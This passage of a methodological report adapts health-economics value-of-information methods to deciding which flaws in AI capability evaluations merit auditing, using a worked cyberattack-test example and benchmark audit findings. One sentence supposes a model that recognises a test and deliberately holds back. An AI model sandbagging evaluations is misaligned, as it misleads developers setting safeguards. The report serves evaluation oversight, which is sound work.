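They applied this to a calculation of whether doctors should prescribe exercise, which they had simplified from one used for guidance in England. The prescription was supposed to improve health by reducing heart disease, stroke and diabetes. One step multiplied the risk of a disease in inactive people by the relative risk for people who exercise, which is correct by definition and so needed no term. Another step assumed that treating someone with both heart disease and a stroke costs as much as treating the two separately. They added a term for that step because the assumption might be wrong.

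They ended up with 48 discrepancy terms, each with an average of zero. They set each term's standard deviation (sd) at 5% of the quantity it corrected. In a normal, bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of values lie within one sd of the average. They then ran the calculation 100,000 times, drawing new values for the inputs and the terms each time.

| Version of the calculation | Average net benefit per person | 95% interval | Probability that the prescription is cost-effective |
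|---|---|---|---|
| Original | £247 | −£315 to £1,002 | 0.77 |
| With 48 discrepancy terms | £247 | −£886 to £1,444 | 0.66 |
| After rebuilding the weakest part | £71 | −£273 to £572 | 0.59 |

The terms did not change the best estimate but made it much less certain. Learning all 48 errors would have reduced the variance (the square of the sd) twice as much as learning the true values of all the ordinary inputs.

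To find the weakest part, Strong and colleagues calculated a "main effect" for each term. This is the share of the result's variance that they could expect to remove by learning that term exactly:

main effect of a term = expected reduction in variance from learning the term ÷ total variance

The researchers reported main effects above 5% for eight terms, although their table gives the eighth as 4.9%. None of the other 40 exceeded 2.5%. All eight terms corrected the proportions of people who would end up in each state of health. The original calculation assumed that the share of people who kept exercising would stay constant, so the researchers rebuilt that part to let people give up exercise gradually.

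The rebuilt version had a narrower range of uncertainty but a much lower average. The discrepancy terms had correctly identified where to look, but because their averages were zero, they did not indicate that the original was too optimistic. An analyst who has reason to think an error goes in one direction should give its term a non-zero average. Strong and colleagues point out that this amounts to judging the original calculation wrong.

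The 5% figure was their informal judgement, so they tested whether it mattered. They sorted the terms into four groups and halved, kept or doubled the spread in each. The same terms dominated in all 81 combinations.

Applying the method to AI evaluations requires discrepancy terms that also cover programming errors and similar mistakes. Strong and colleagues excluded these because their terms were for the gap between reality and a calculation that works as intended, but an evaluation audit looks for mistakes as well. A particular bug may well be absent and have no effect, or be present and ruin a tenth of the results, with little chance of anything in between. A normal distribution describes one such bug poorly, though it may be reasonable for the combined effect of many small ones.

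### The expected value of model improvement

Main effects measure how much each error contributes to uncertainty about the result, but not whether the error could change the decision. In the thesis *Managing Structural Uncertainty in Health Economic Decision Models*, Strong (2012) therefore switched to the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI), which is the expected gain from learning the error terms exactly.

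The thesis applies this to an old calculation that compared two HIV drugs taken together with one taken alone. Strong considered three possible weaknesses separately and found that learning the errors from each would be worth very different amounts per patient:

- £7.86 for the assumption that the risk of death in each stage of the disease stays constant over time;
- £110.21 for the assumption that the combined treatment keeps its full effect for 20 years;
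- £699.06 for the assumption that a patient's future depends only on their present stage, and not on how they reached it.

Strong concluded that the first weakness did not justify building a more complicated calculation, while the third might. For these figures, Strong valued a year of life at £12,000 so that the decision would be close. At £30,000, the combined treatment was almost certainly the better choice, so the same flaws had little chance of affecting the decision, and learning any of the errors was worth practically nothing.

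The expected value of model improvement is the expected gain from improving the calculation before deciding. Strong and Oakley (2014), in *When is a model good enough?*, treat the value of learning all the discrepancy terms as roughly an upper limit on this gain. A real improvement usually achieves less because it introduces new unknowns. For example, changing a model so that a drug's effect fades over time requires an estimate of how quickly it fades.

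A developer could use the same limit when deciding whether to replace an evaluation. Suppose learning all of a test's errors would add $1 million to the value of the decisions that depend on it. Spending $3 million to build a better test would not be worthwhile for those decisions, especially since the new test would have flaws too.

### Evidence from past audits

Past audits can show how often a type of flaw occurs. One example is OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source software. A model writes a fix for each problem and is scored by hidden tests, which are programs that check whether the code works. OpenAI had created the benchmark in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an earlier one, and had three experts review each candidate problem.

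OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that many faults survived. In a new audit of 138 problems, at least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the sample, the tests insisted on details that the description did not require. One test looked for a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out, and another 5.1% had other flaws.

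The audit establishes only that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, have serious flaws. OpenAI chose the 138 problems it audited because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct solutions cause failures, so they are much more common among problems that a model fails. Applying the 59.4% to all 500 problems would therefore be a mistake, and would imply that nearly 300 were flawed.

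It also provides little evidence about tests that accept wrong solutions, because those tests let a model pass, and most of them would be among the 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit. *Automated Benchmark Auditing* cites earlier research that found insufficient tests in 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified. A developer who audits only the tasks its model failed will likewise find points that the model should have gained but few that it should have lost, so the corrected score will tend to be too high.

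OpenAI also found that models from three companies, including its own, had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the problem statement did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned about the parameter from the software's release notes, so contamination helped it pass a faulty test.

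Estimating the two flaws separately is therefore risky. An analyst might add points to a model's score because faulty tests reject good solutions, even though the model had already passed many of those tests from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has since been audited too.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, a study from May 2026, offers much broader evidence. Its researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major flaws in 25.7% of tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. It flagged major flaws most often in safety and alignment benchmarks (42.2%) and least often in mathematics (13.2%). The audit cost about $0.60 per task on average.

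The researchers then checked samples of the findings by hand:

| Sample | Findings checked | Fully confirmed | At least partly confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major flaws, from 12 well-known benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor flaws, from the same benchmarks | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major flaws in SWE-bench Verified, using records of models' attempts | 25 | 92% | 96% |

So the 25.7% includes false alarms and leaves out flaws that the AI missed. When Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers fixed 21 issues on their own initiative, the automated audit had fully identified 14 of them, with access to records of models' attempts. Without such records, it reported major flaws in 21 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, while OpenAI's engineers found 82 in a subset. The two audits used different criteria, but the gap in counts is large enough that a developer should be wary when an AI that has only read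 the tasks reports no flaws.

A faulty test affects a model's score only if it wrongly passes or fails that model, so the share of flawed tasks is not the same as the error in the score. The study partly measured this error by removing flagged tasks and recalculating scores. For the leading systems on SWE-bench Verified, removing tasks with major flaws raised scores by 4 to 5 points, and removing tasks with either major or minor flaws raised them by 11 to 13.

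These increases probably overstate the error. Removing a task amounts to assuming that a model would do as well on a repaired version as it does on the remaining tasks. If the flagged tasks are also harder than average, the model would still fail many of them after the repair. A better approach is to repair a sample of flawed tasks and rerun the model.

### Using expert judgement

Some errors have little relevant past evidence, so the analyst has to ask experts about them. For example, an audit of another company's model can show that weak elicitation is possible, but it may reveal little about how much an evaluation underestimates the ability of a new model with different tools.

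Structured expert judgement is a way of doing this that is meant to limit bias. Typically, several experts first give their answers separately, so that the most senior or confident person does not set the figure for everyone. They then compare reasons, revise their answers and either agree on a distribution or let the analyst average theirs. The analyst can also ask them to predict the results of completed audits and give more weight to those who predict well.

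The questions should be about observable things, as they are when Strong and colleagues divide up a calculation. "How strong is our elicitation?" is hard to answer consistently. An easier question is how many of 50 failed tasks the model would solve with ten times the compute, and the developer could later find out whose answer was right.

Experts also find it easier to give a range than an sd. Suppose they are 90% sure that better elicitation would change the score by between −8 and +12 points. In a normal distribution, the average is the midpoint of this range, +2. A 90% range is about 3.3 sds wide, so a range of 20 points implies an sd of about 6. People usually give ranges that are too narrow, so it is sensible to err on the wide side.

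The analyst should then combine all the terms and check whether the total is believable. If the distributions imply a one in four chance that the model could solve 80% of the tasks, and every expert thinks that absurd, at least one of the distributions is wrong. Even with these checks, the numbers remain judgements. Strong and colleagues thought their informal estimates were good enough to find the weak parts of a calculation, but that fully describing the calculation's uncertainty would need more careful work.

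### The terms in the running example

Suppose the developer has done all this for its cyberattack test and settled on four terms. Each term is added to the score of 42%, so a positive term means the test made the model look less capable than it is.

| Source of error | Average (points) | sd (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tests | +3 | 4 |
| Weak elicitation | +2 | 6 |
| Contamination | −2 | 2 |
| Sampling error | 0 | 3 |

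"Wrong tests" covers grading errors in both directions. The average of +3 could come from tests that reject correct solutions on 4% of the tasks and accept wrong ones on 1%.

The elicitation term uses the experts' range above. It can be negative because a set-up can also give the model too much help, such as hints that a real attacker would not have. It has the largest standard deviation because the developer has not yet tried a bigger budget or better tools.

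The contamination term is negative because any answers the model memorised would have raised its score. Sampling error comes from using a limited number of tasks, and its average is zero because chance is as likely to help the model as to hurt it. A test of 270 independent tasks would give an sd of about 3 points. Checking the graders would not reduce this error, and repeating the same tasks would reduce only the part that comes from the model's variability between runs. The developer would need new tasks to reduce the rest.

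To keep the example short, there is no term for a model that recognises the test and holds back. A developer who suspected this would need to add one. (The list can also only include flaws that somebody has thought of.)

Adding the averages to the score gives the best estimate of the model's true capability:

42 + 3 + 2 − 2 + 0 = 45

The threshold is 50, so the margin is 5 points instead of the raw score's 8. Standard safeguards are still the better choice, by an expected $5 million a year.

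If the four errors are independent, their variances add up to 16 + 36 + 4 + 9 = 65, so the overall standard deviation is about 8.1 points. If the errors are also normally distributed, the model's true capability has a 27% chance of being above 50. Elicitation accounts for 55% of the variance, wrong tests for 25%, sampling error for 14% and contamination for 6%.

The errors may not be quite independent. If the model memorised a lot, faulty tests probably lowered its score less, so the first and third terms would tend to fall together. A correlation of 0.5 between them would raise the overall sd from 8.1 to about 8.5, too little to matter much here.

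Normal distributions are another convenience, used in the example because they are easy to add. They give the contamination term a 16% chance of being positive, which would mean that seeing the answers made the model do worse. Strong and colleagues used other distributions for quantities with natural limits, and a careful analyst would do the same.

A bigger concern is whether the standard deviations are right. Halving, keeping or doubling the standard deviation of each of the three judged terms gives 27 combinations. Elicitation has the largest of the three in only 17 of them, and wrong tests have the largest in most of the others. This ranking is much less secure than the one for the exercise prescription, so the developer should question its experts further about elicitation and wrong tests before relying on it.

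### Correcting flaws of known size

The developer can correct for a term's average immediately, which is how the estimate went from 42 to 45. An audit is useful only for reducing the remaining uncertainty, which the term's sd measures.

Suppose the developer discovers that a crash in the grader caused it to reject correct solutions on exactly 6% of the tasks. That error is larger than any of the four averages in the table, but the developer already knows its size, so auditing the crash would waste money. The developer should simply add 6 points to the score, which brings the best estimate to 51 and makes stronger safeguards the better choice.

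A correction can still affect whether other audits are worth doing, because it changes the margin. At 51, the estimate would be only one point from the threshold, so a fairly small surprise about elicitation or the remaining tests could reverse the decision again.

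## Finding which flaws could change the decision

The developer in the running example has a best estimate of 45%, a capability threshold of 50% and four errors of uncertain size. Some of these errors may be unable to change the choice between standard and stronger safeguards, however uncertain they are. The easiest way to identify these errors is to work out how large each one would have to be to reverse the choice. The developer can then calculate the value of removing all the uncertainty at once, and finally the value of learning about each flaw separately.

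### Threshold analysis

Panels that write clinical guidelines face a similar problem. A panel may have to choose among dozens of treatments from trials that each compared only two or three, and many of those trials have weaknesses. Statisticians combine the trials in a network meta-analysis, which estimates how every treatment compares with every other, including pairs that no trial compared directly. In *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016) asked how large the bias in each comparison would have to be to change the decision, and what the new recommendation would be.

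The answer to the first question is the size of error that would reverse the decision. This is usually called a threshold, but this report calls it the "reversal point" to avoid confusion with capability thresholds. The analyst calculates it without estimating any bias, then judges whether an error that large is possible.

Phillippo, Dias and colleagues tried this on two NICE guidelines in *Threshold Analysis as an Alternative to GRADE for Assessing Confidence* (2019). The first covered social anxiety, with 41 treatments, 100 studies and 84 direct comparisons. Group cognitive behavioural therapy combined with the drug phenelzine reduced symptoms the most. Only five of the 84 comparisons had a reversal point below 0.8 standard deviations of patients' symptom scores, a difference psychologists regard as large. In all five, the new recommendation would have been cognitive therapy, which ranked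 second. The researchers judged that errors in the other 79 comparisons could not realistically be big enough to change the recommendation, so reviewers could concentrate on these five.

The second guideline covered drugs that prevent migraine, and its recommendations were much more sensitive to error. An error of 0.09 headache days a month, or about two hours, would have added a fourth treatment to the three recommended ones. But the error would have had to make that drug look worse than it was, and bias in a trial usually makes a drug look better. Bias was therefore unlikely to have changed the recommendations, although chance variation could have.

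The migraine evidence also had ratings from GRADE, a widely used system for grading the quality of evidence. Phillippo and colleagues found no relationship between these ratings and the reversal points. Poor evidence sometimes had no influence on the recommendation, so a developer that audits its worst-looking evaluations first could waste effort on ones that have no influence on its deployment decision.

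Recommendations are often fairly robust, but not always. *Sensitivity of Treatment Decisions to Bias Adjustment in Network Meta-Analysis*, a conference abstract that applied the method to several NICE guidelines, reports that most recommendations could withstand plausible bias in all but a few studies or comparisons. *Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations* looked at preventing accidents to young children and found that the recommendation on falls was robust, but a small change in the evidence would have altered the one on poisoning.

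The calculation is simple when the decision depends on an average. Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis*, divide the gap between the best option and its rival by the influence of the evidence on that gap:

reversal point = gap between the options ÷ change in the gap per unit of error

In the running example, each point of error moves the estimate by one point, so an error must exceed its average by the full 5-point margin to change the decision. If the developer instead averaged four equally weighted tests, an error in one of them would have to exceed its average by 20 points, so even a badly flawed test might not change the decision.

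| Source of error | Average (points) | Error that would reverse the choice | Is it possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | +2 | Above +7 | Yes. The experts' 90% range extends to +12. |
| Wrong tests | +3 | Above +8 | Yes, for example if graders reject correct solutions on more than 9% of tasks and accept wrong ones on 1%. |
| Sampling error | 0 | Above +5 | Yes, but it would take unusually bad luck. |
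| Contamination | −2 | Above +3 | No. Leaked answers can raise a score but hardly lower it. |

Learning more about contamination would not change the developer's choice of standard safeguards. Even if there was none, the error would be zero instead of −2, and the best estimate would rise from 45 to 47, still below 50. If contamination was worse than expected, standard safeguards would look even more suitable.

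Testing errors one at a time can miss combinations that matter. If wrong tests had lowered the score by 6 points and weak elicitation by 5, neither error alone would change the decision, but together they would, by raising the best estimate to 51. Phillippo and colleagues found a similar case among clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks, where one three-arm trial supplied two of the comparisons. An error in the second comparison alone would have had to multiply the odds of death by almost 200 to make a particular rival treatment the best choice. With an error of about 15% in the first comparison, an error of 2% in the second was enough. Analysts can plot which combinations of two errors, and sometimes three, leave the decision unchanged, but with more errors the results become very hard to display or interpret.

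When one cause could bias several results, the analyst can adjust them all together. In the social anxiety guideline, Phillippo and colleagues considered whether patients' knowledge of their treatment had exaggerated the benefits of every psychological therapy. To change the recommendation, the exaggeration would have had to be 1.54 standard deviations, which would mean that most of the therapies were harmful. A developer could use the same approach for a fault in the software that runs all its tests.

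A very small reversal point is little reason to worry when two options are nearly equal, because choosing the wrong one does little harm. In the heart attack example, one trial found practically no difference between two treatments, so a change of about 1% in the odds would have reversed their order. Phillippo and colleagues suggested that, if costs and side effects were not an issue, a panel would probably recommend either of them, along with a third that was about as good. Threshold analysis does not measure the harm from a wrong choice or the probability of an error beyond the reversal point, so the next step is to add both to the analysis.

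### EVPI as a ceiling on all audits

EVPI compares two averages. The first is the net benefit the developer would expect if it could learn everything before choosing. The second is what it expects from the best choice it can make now. In symbols, where θ stands for all the unknown quantities, NB for net benefit and E for an average over the unknowns:

EVPI = E[max NB(option, θ)] − max E[NB(option, θ)]

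Each "max" means taking the best option. In the first term, the developer picks the best option for each possible value of θ and then averages the results. In the second, it has to average over θ first and then pick one option for all values.

A computer can estimate the EVPI by drawing random values for all four errors thousands of times. If one draw gives a true capability of 38%, standard safeguards were the right choice and perfect information would have gained nothing. If another gives 57%, stronger safeguards would have been better by $7 million a year, which is what perfect information would have gained. The EVPI is the average gain over all the draws. Calculating it takes almost no extra computing once an analyst has simulated the net benefits, as Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2015) point out in *Estimating the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information in Health Economic Evaluations*.

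For the running example, the EVPI is about $1.32 million a year. There is a 26.8% chance that the model's true capability is above 50%, and if it is, standard safeguards are worse by an average of $4.92 million. Multiplying the two gives the EVPI.

The probability of a wrong decision can, by itself, greatly exaggerate how much the uncertainty matters, because some wrong decisions lead to only small losses (Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio, 2015, *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value of Information*). If each point of capability were worth $1,000 instead of $1 million, the developer would still have a 26.8% chance of choosing wrongly, but perfect information would be worth only $1,320.

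The EVPI is an upper limit on the combined value of all the audits. If the release decision will stand for one year and the audits would cost $2 million in total, the developer should not do all of them for this decision alone, even if they were certain to find every error. The limit covers only the flaws the developer has listed.

The EVPI also depends strongly on the margin. The following table keeps the errors the same and changes only how far the best estimate is below the threshold.

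| Margin (points) | EVPI per year | Most that learning about elicitation could be worth | Most that learning about wrong tests could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.22 million | $2.39 million | $1.60 million |
| 5 | $1.32 million | $680,000 | $202,000 |
| 10 | $416,000 | $119,000 | $8,000 |
| 20 | $17,000 | About $700 | Less than $1 |

At a margin of 20 points, the ceiling is about $17,000 for everything, and a developer could reasonably stop there. The uncertainty about the model's capability is exactly as large as before, but the decision hardly depends on it. (This conclusion relies on the linear loss in the example. With a small chance of a catastrophe, a margin of 20 points might not be reassuring at all.)

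### EVPPI for each flaw

If the EVPI is large enough to justify some auditing, the developer can ask which flaws account for it. Jackson and colleagues write the EVPPI like this, with φ for the one quantity learned exactly:

EVPPI(φ) = E over φ [max E[NB(option, θ) given φ]] − max E[NB(option, θ)]

If the developer learned that the elicitation error was exactly +9, which is 7 points above the average it had assumed, its best estimate would rise from 45 to 52 and it would switch to stronger safeguards. The gain from switching would be $2 million a year in expectation, since the developer still would not know the other three errors. If the elicitation error were +4, the best estimate would be 47, so the developer would not switch and there would be no gain. The EVPPI averages these gains over every possible elicitation error.

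With two options, linear losses and a normally distributed finding, there is a formula for this average. Let *k* be the value of one point of capability, *m* the margin and *s* the sd of what the developer would learn, meaning how much its best estimate is likely to move:

EVPPI = *k* × *s* × L(*m*/*s*)

L is the unit normal loss function. It gives the average amount by which a standard normal variable exceeds a given value, counting zero whenever it falls short:

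L(*z*) = φ(*z*) − *z* × (1 − Φ(*z*))

In this formula, φ(*z*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *z* and Φ(*z*) is the area to the left of it. Any spreadsheet can calculate both. L is about 0.40 when *z* is 0, 0.083 when it is 1 and 0.0085 when it is 2, so the value of auditing a flaw falls very quickly once the margin exceeds about one sd of what the audit could reveal.

For elicitation, *m*/*s* is 5/6, or 0.83, and L(0.83) is about 0.113. The EVPPI is therefore $1 million × 6 × 0.113, or roughly $680,000 a year. The same calculation gives the EVPPI for each of the other errors, and it gives the EVPI when *s* is the overall sd of 8.1 points.

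| What the developer learns | *s* (points) | Chance that it reverses the choice | Average gain if it does | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four errors (EVPI) | 8.1 | 26.8% | $4.92 million | $1.32 million |
| Weak elicitation | 6 | 20.2% | $3.36 million | $680,000 |
| Wrong tests | 4 | 10.6% | $1.92 million | $202,000 |
| Sampling error | 3 | 4.8% | $1.24 million | $59,000 |
| Contamination | 2 | 0.6% | $0.65 million | $4,000 |

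The four separate values add up to about $946,000, which is less than the EVPI because some combinations of errors would reverse the choice even though none of those errors would do so alone.

Elicitation is clearly the most promising place to look. Investigating the graders could be worthwhile if it cost well under $202,000. The developer would probably not write hundreds of new tasks just to reduce sampling error, since even an unlimited supply of tasks would be worth only $59,000 for this decision.

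These ceilings apply only to audits that give information about a single flaw, because the EVPPI of a quantity limits the value of data that bear on that quantity alone (Jackson, Presanis and colleagues, 2017, *Value of Information*). If engineers rerun failed tasks with better tools and read the results, they may also discover broken graders, and the audit could then be worth more than the EVPPI of elicitation.

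The $4,000 for contamination is an artefact of the normal distribution, which leaves a 0.6% chance of errors above +3. Threshold analysis has already shown that contamination cannot reverse the choice by itself, so its EVPPI should be zero. With an exponential distribution that has the same average and sd but no positive values, the EVPPI of contamination is exactly zero, and the EVPI hardly changes, falling from $1.32 million to $1.31 million.

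The sum is small here, but the same mistake could be expensive in a decision worth billions. When an EVPPI comes mostly from rare values, the analyst should check that those values are possible.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If wrong tests and contamination had a correlation of 0.5, the overall sd would rise only slightly, but the EVPPI of wrong tests would double to about $417,000. Learning that faulty tests had lowered the model's score by more than expected would also suggest that it had memorised less, so the best estimate would move further (*s* in the formula would be 5 points instead of 4). Investigating contamination alone would still be worth nothing, because finding none would raise the best estimate to 49 at most, assuming the average wrong-tests error rises in proportion.

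The judged standard deviations matter even more. Halving the standard deviation for elicitation from 6 points to 3 reduces its EVPPI to $59,000, and doubling it to 12 raises the EVPPI to $2.7 million. An EVPPI calculated from one round of expert judgement is therefore precise enough to separate a flaw worth hundreds of thousands of dollars from one worth almost nothing, but a 20% difference between two audits is not a good reason to choose one over the other.

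### Calculating EVPPI by simulation

The formula no longer works if there are several deployment options, if the loss jumps at the threshold, or if a bug is either absent or ruinous. In these cases, the analyst has to simulate.

The obvious method is nested simulation, which has one loop inside another. In the outer loop, the computer draws a value for the flaw of interest, such as an elicitation error of +9. In the inner loop, it keeps that value fixed, draws the other unknowns many times and averages the net benefit of each option. It records the highest average, then returns to the outer loop and draws a new elicitation error. At the end, it averages the recorded averages and subtracts the expected net benefit of the option that looks best today.

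The inner loop is necessary because the developer would have to choose without knowing the other errors. If the computer picked the best option after a single inner draw, this would amount to assuming that the developer knew those errors too, and the result would be the EVPI. Heath and colleagues cite a recommendation of around 10,000 draws in each loop, which comes to 100 million calculations for each flaw. This is feasible for the running example but impractical if each calculation takes even a second.

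Mark Strong, Jeremy Oakley and Alan Brennan published a much faster method in 2014. As Heath and colleagues describe it, the analyst needs only one set of simulations:

1. Draw values for all the unknowns, perhaps 10,000 times.
2. Calculate the net benefit of every option in each draw.
3. For each option, fit a curve that predicts its net benefit from the flaw of interest alone.
4. In each draw, read the predicted net benefits off the curves and take the highest.
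5. Average these highest values, then subtract the highest of the options' average predictions.

Draws with an elicitation error of about +9 have different net benefits because their other errors differ. The curve passes through the middle of these values, so it estimates the average net benefit for that elicitation error, which the inner loop would otherwise have to calculate.

In the running example, the analyst can plot the advantage of standard safeguards against the elicitation error for each draw. The draws scatter around a straight line that falls by $1 million for each point of error and crosses zero at +7. When the error is above +7, stronger safeguards are better, and the gain from switching to them is the line's distance below zero. Averaged over all the draws, with zero for those where the error is below +7, the gain is about $680,000.

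The analyst can reuse the same draws for every other flaw, fitting a new curve each time. To value two flaws together, the analyst fits a surface with two inputs instead of a curve. Heath and colleagues report that common fitting methods are fast for fewer than about five inputs, but larger groups need slower methods. Jackson and colleagues needed more than 5,000 draws for their example and got somewhat different answers from different fitting methods, so they advise trying more than one. Their free package for the statistical language R, called voi, does the fitting.

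An older version of the idea needs no curve fitting. The analyst sorts the draws by the size of the flaw, divides them into groups and picks the best option for each group. Heath and colleagues warn that the answer depends heavily on the number of groups. The result is the EVPI if each group contains only one draw, and zero if all the draws are in one group.

### Comparison with variance shares and one-way sensitivity analysis

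Both of the simpler ways to rank uncertainties can mislead a developer about audits.

One approach is to use each error's share of the variance, which in the running example ranges from 55% for elicitation down to 6% for contamination. This ranks the errors in the same order as EVPPI, as it always does when the errors are independent and normal and affect the estimate equally. But the proportions are very different. Elicitation has nine times the variance of contamination but 170 times its EVPPI, even with the normal curve's artefact included.

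Variance shares also don't depend on the margin. At 20 points from the threshold, elicitation would still account for 55% of the variance, but learning about it would be worth only about $700.

The order can also change when an error is lopsided. Suppose there is a 5% chance that 40 of the model's 42 points came from leaked answers, and a 95% chance that none did. The average contamination error is still −2, but its standard deviation is 8.7 points, and it now accounts for 55% of the variance, compared with 26% for elicitation. A developer that ranked flaws by variance would investigate contamination first. But the investigation could not affect the decision, because the best estimate would be 47 if there was no leak and 7 if there was one, and standard safeguards are the better choice in both cases.

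Variance shares suit a developer who wants to publish an accurate score. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues show that the reduction in variance is itself an EVPPI when the task is to estimate a number and the loss is squared error. A developer choosing between safeguards needs a loss that reflects each safeguard's benefits and drawbacks.

The other common method is one-way sensitivity analysis, where the analyst sets one unknown to a low value and then a high one, keeping the rest at their best estimates. When each unknown is varied across its 95% range, the model's estimated capability runs from 33 to 57 for elicitation, 37 to 53 for wrong tests, 39 to 51 for sampling error, and 41 to 49 for contamination. The first three ranges cross the threshold, but the ranges alone do not show that learning about elicitation is worth more than eleven times as much as learning about sampling error.

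Jackson and colleagues compared the methods in a model of air pollution, using a transport policy that would be adopted only if it prevented at least 500 strokes a year. They estimated that it would prevent 375, with a 95% range of roughly 120 to 800, so the best choice was not to adopt it. One-way analysis and EVPPI both identified the share of pollution that comes from transport as the most important unknown. EVPPI also showed that learning this share exactly was worth the equivalent of 14 strokes prevented, compared with 31 for learning everything. The relationship between pollution and stroke risk was worth 5, and the background level of pollution less than 1. A health department could compare those figures with the cost of a study.

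Holding everything else at its best estimate also lowered the estimate of strokes prevented from 375 to 329, because the effects of pollution are not linear. If the policy had needed to prevent only 350 strokes, the one-way analysis would have started from the wrong decision.

One-way analysis is still a quick first check, and threshold analysis is a version of it focused on the decision. A developer with 40 suspected flaws could use threshold analysis to find those that clearly could not change the decision alone, check that they could not change it in combination with others, and estimate distributions only for the rest.

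### An informal screen: the six-point swing

People under time pressure often make this kind of judgement without calculating anything. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) give an example in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They propose audits that test whether researchers understand work done largely by AI, and illustrate them with two fictional cases, which they edited from AI-generated drafts.

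In one case, a three-person team is preparing the evaluation report for a model about to be released. The first benchmark run shows a six-point swing on one reasoning test, mostly in one part of the data. An engineer thinks the cause could be a bug in the order the data loads, competition for resources on a shared cluster, or ordinary variation between runs. The engineer reruns the tests with a new random seed on a reserved machine, gets results in line with past ones, and sends the report. Finding the cause would have taken about two days, and the report is due that week.

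The engineer argues that the cause doesn't matter, because a loading bug would affect only that portion of the data, and that portion's scores in the second run were within a point of their historical values. But when the auditor asks what justified excluding the first run, the engineer has no answer. Bodkin and colleagues call the impact analysis flawed, because changing the seed and the machine did not show that the result was valid. They still pass the team, since their audit tests understanding and the engineer understood the problem when questioned. Passing the team doesn't mean they endorse the decision to leave the swing unexplained.

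The engineer was right to ask whether the cause could change anything, but considered only its effect on the reported score. The case includes no capability threshold or margin, so nobody can tell whether six points is a lot.

Suppose the same thing had happened in the running example, with the first run six points higher than the second, and the second run giving the best estimate of 45. The explanations have different consequences:

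- If competition for resources spoiled the first run, the developer can ignore it, and the estimate stays at 45.
- If the difference was ordinary variation, both runs are equally good. The developer should average them, which raises the estimate to 48.
- If a long-standing loading bug had lowered the second run and all the historical scores, and the first run happened to escape it, the estimate should be 51. Agreement with past results would then be no reassurance, because the past results would be wrong too.

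Only the last possibility would reverse the choice of safeguards, and the gain from switching would be $1 million a year. If the developer gave it a 10% chance, finding the cause would be worth up to $100,000 a year. Two days of an engineer's time would probably cost much less than that, although a delayed release could cost more. If the margin had been 20 points, none of the three explanations would have come close to changing the decision, and the engineer could reasonably have decided not to investigate the swing.

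## Valuing a particular audit before running it

The EVPPI of a flaw is the expected value of learning its exact size, but the reviewers in an audit check only some of the tasks, and they make mistakes. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) accounts for both, so the developer can compare it directly with the cost of a particular audit.

### Averaging over possible findings

Suppose the developer in the running example is considering having a team of engineers rerun the failed tasks with better tools and ten times the compute to estimate the elicitation error. An attacker might still know tricks that the team did not try, so suppose the error in the team's estimate would have an sd of 4 points.

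The analyst can value this effort before anyone starts work:

1. Imagine a finding, for example that the elicitation error is +10.
2. Update the estimate. The developer had expected +2, with an sd of 6. The new finding is more precise than that but still imperfect, so the developer should move about 69% of the way towards it, to +7.5.
3. Choose again. The best estimate of the model's capability rises from 45 to 50.5, so stronger safeguards become the better choice.
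4. Record the gain from switching, which is about $0.5 million a year.
5. Repeat this for every other possible finding and average the gains, giving more weight to the likelier findings.

A finding of +6 would raise the best estimate only to 47.8, so the developer would not switch and the gain would be zero. The developer would switch only if the finding were above about +9.2. With perfect information, anything above +7 would be enough.

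Kunst, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently*, give the general formula. With X for the audit's finding, it is:

EVSI = E over X [max E[NB(option, θ) given X]] − max E[NB(option, θ)]

This is the EVPPI formula with the audit's finding in place of the flaw's true size.

### A shortcut for normal errors

When the flaw and the audit's own error both have normal distributions, the analyst doesn't need to go through the findings one by one. Let *s* be the flaw's sd and *v* the variance of the audit's error. The audit would then move the developer's best estimate by an amount with this sd:

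*s*′ = *s* × √(*s*² / (*s*² + *v*))

A perfect audit has *v* = 0, so *s*′ equals *s* and the EVSI equals the EVPPI. As the audit gets less accurate, *s*′ shrinks towards zero. The EVSI comes from the same formula as before, with *s*′ in place of *s*:

EVSI = *k* × *s*′ × L(*m*/*s*′)

For the elicitation effort, *s* is 6 and *v* is 4² = 16, so *s*′ is 6 × √(36/52), or about 5.0 points. With the 5-point margin, the EVSI is about $415,000 a year, which is 61% of the $680,000 that perfect information about elicitation would be worth.

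The EVSI depends heavily on how accurately the team can estimate the flaw's effect. It would be about $595,000 if the error in that estimate had an sd of 2 points, but only $135,000 if the sd were 8 points. The developer should therefore ask the team how accurate it expects its estimate to be before paying for the work.

### How many tasks to check

The developer could also investigate the incorrect tests by having engineers check a random sample of tasks for grading errors. For each task, the correction is +100 points if the model failed but should have passed, −100 if it passed but should have failed, and zero otherwise. The average over the sample estimates the correction to the score on the whole evaluation.

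Suppose each check costs $500 and the corrections have a standard deviation (sd) of 35 points per task. The variance of the audit's error is then 35² divided by the number of tasks checked. Checking 100 tasks gives a variance of 12.25, or an sd of 3.5 points.

The table's last column is the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS), which is the total EVSI across every decision the audit informs, minus the audit's full cost. Here it includes only the EVSI for this release decision over one year and the cost of checking the tasks.

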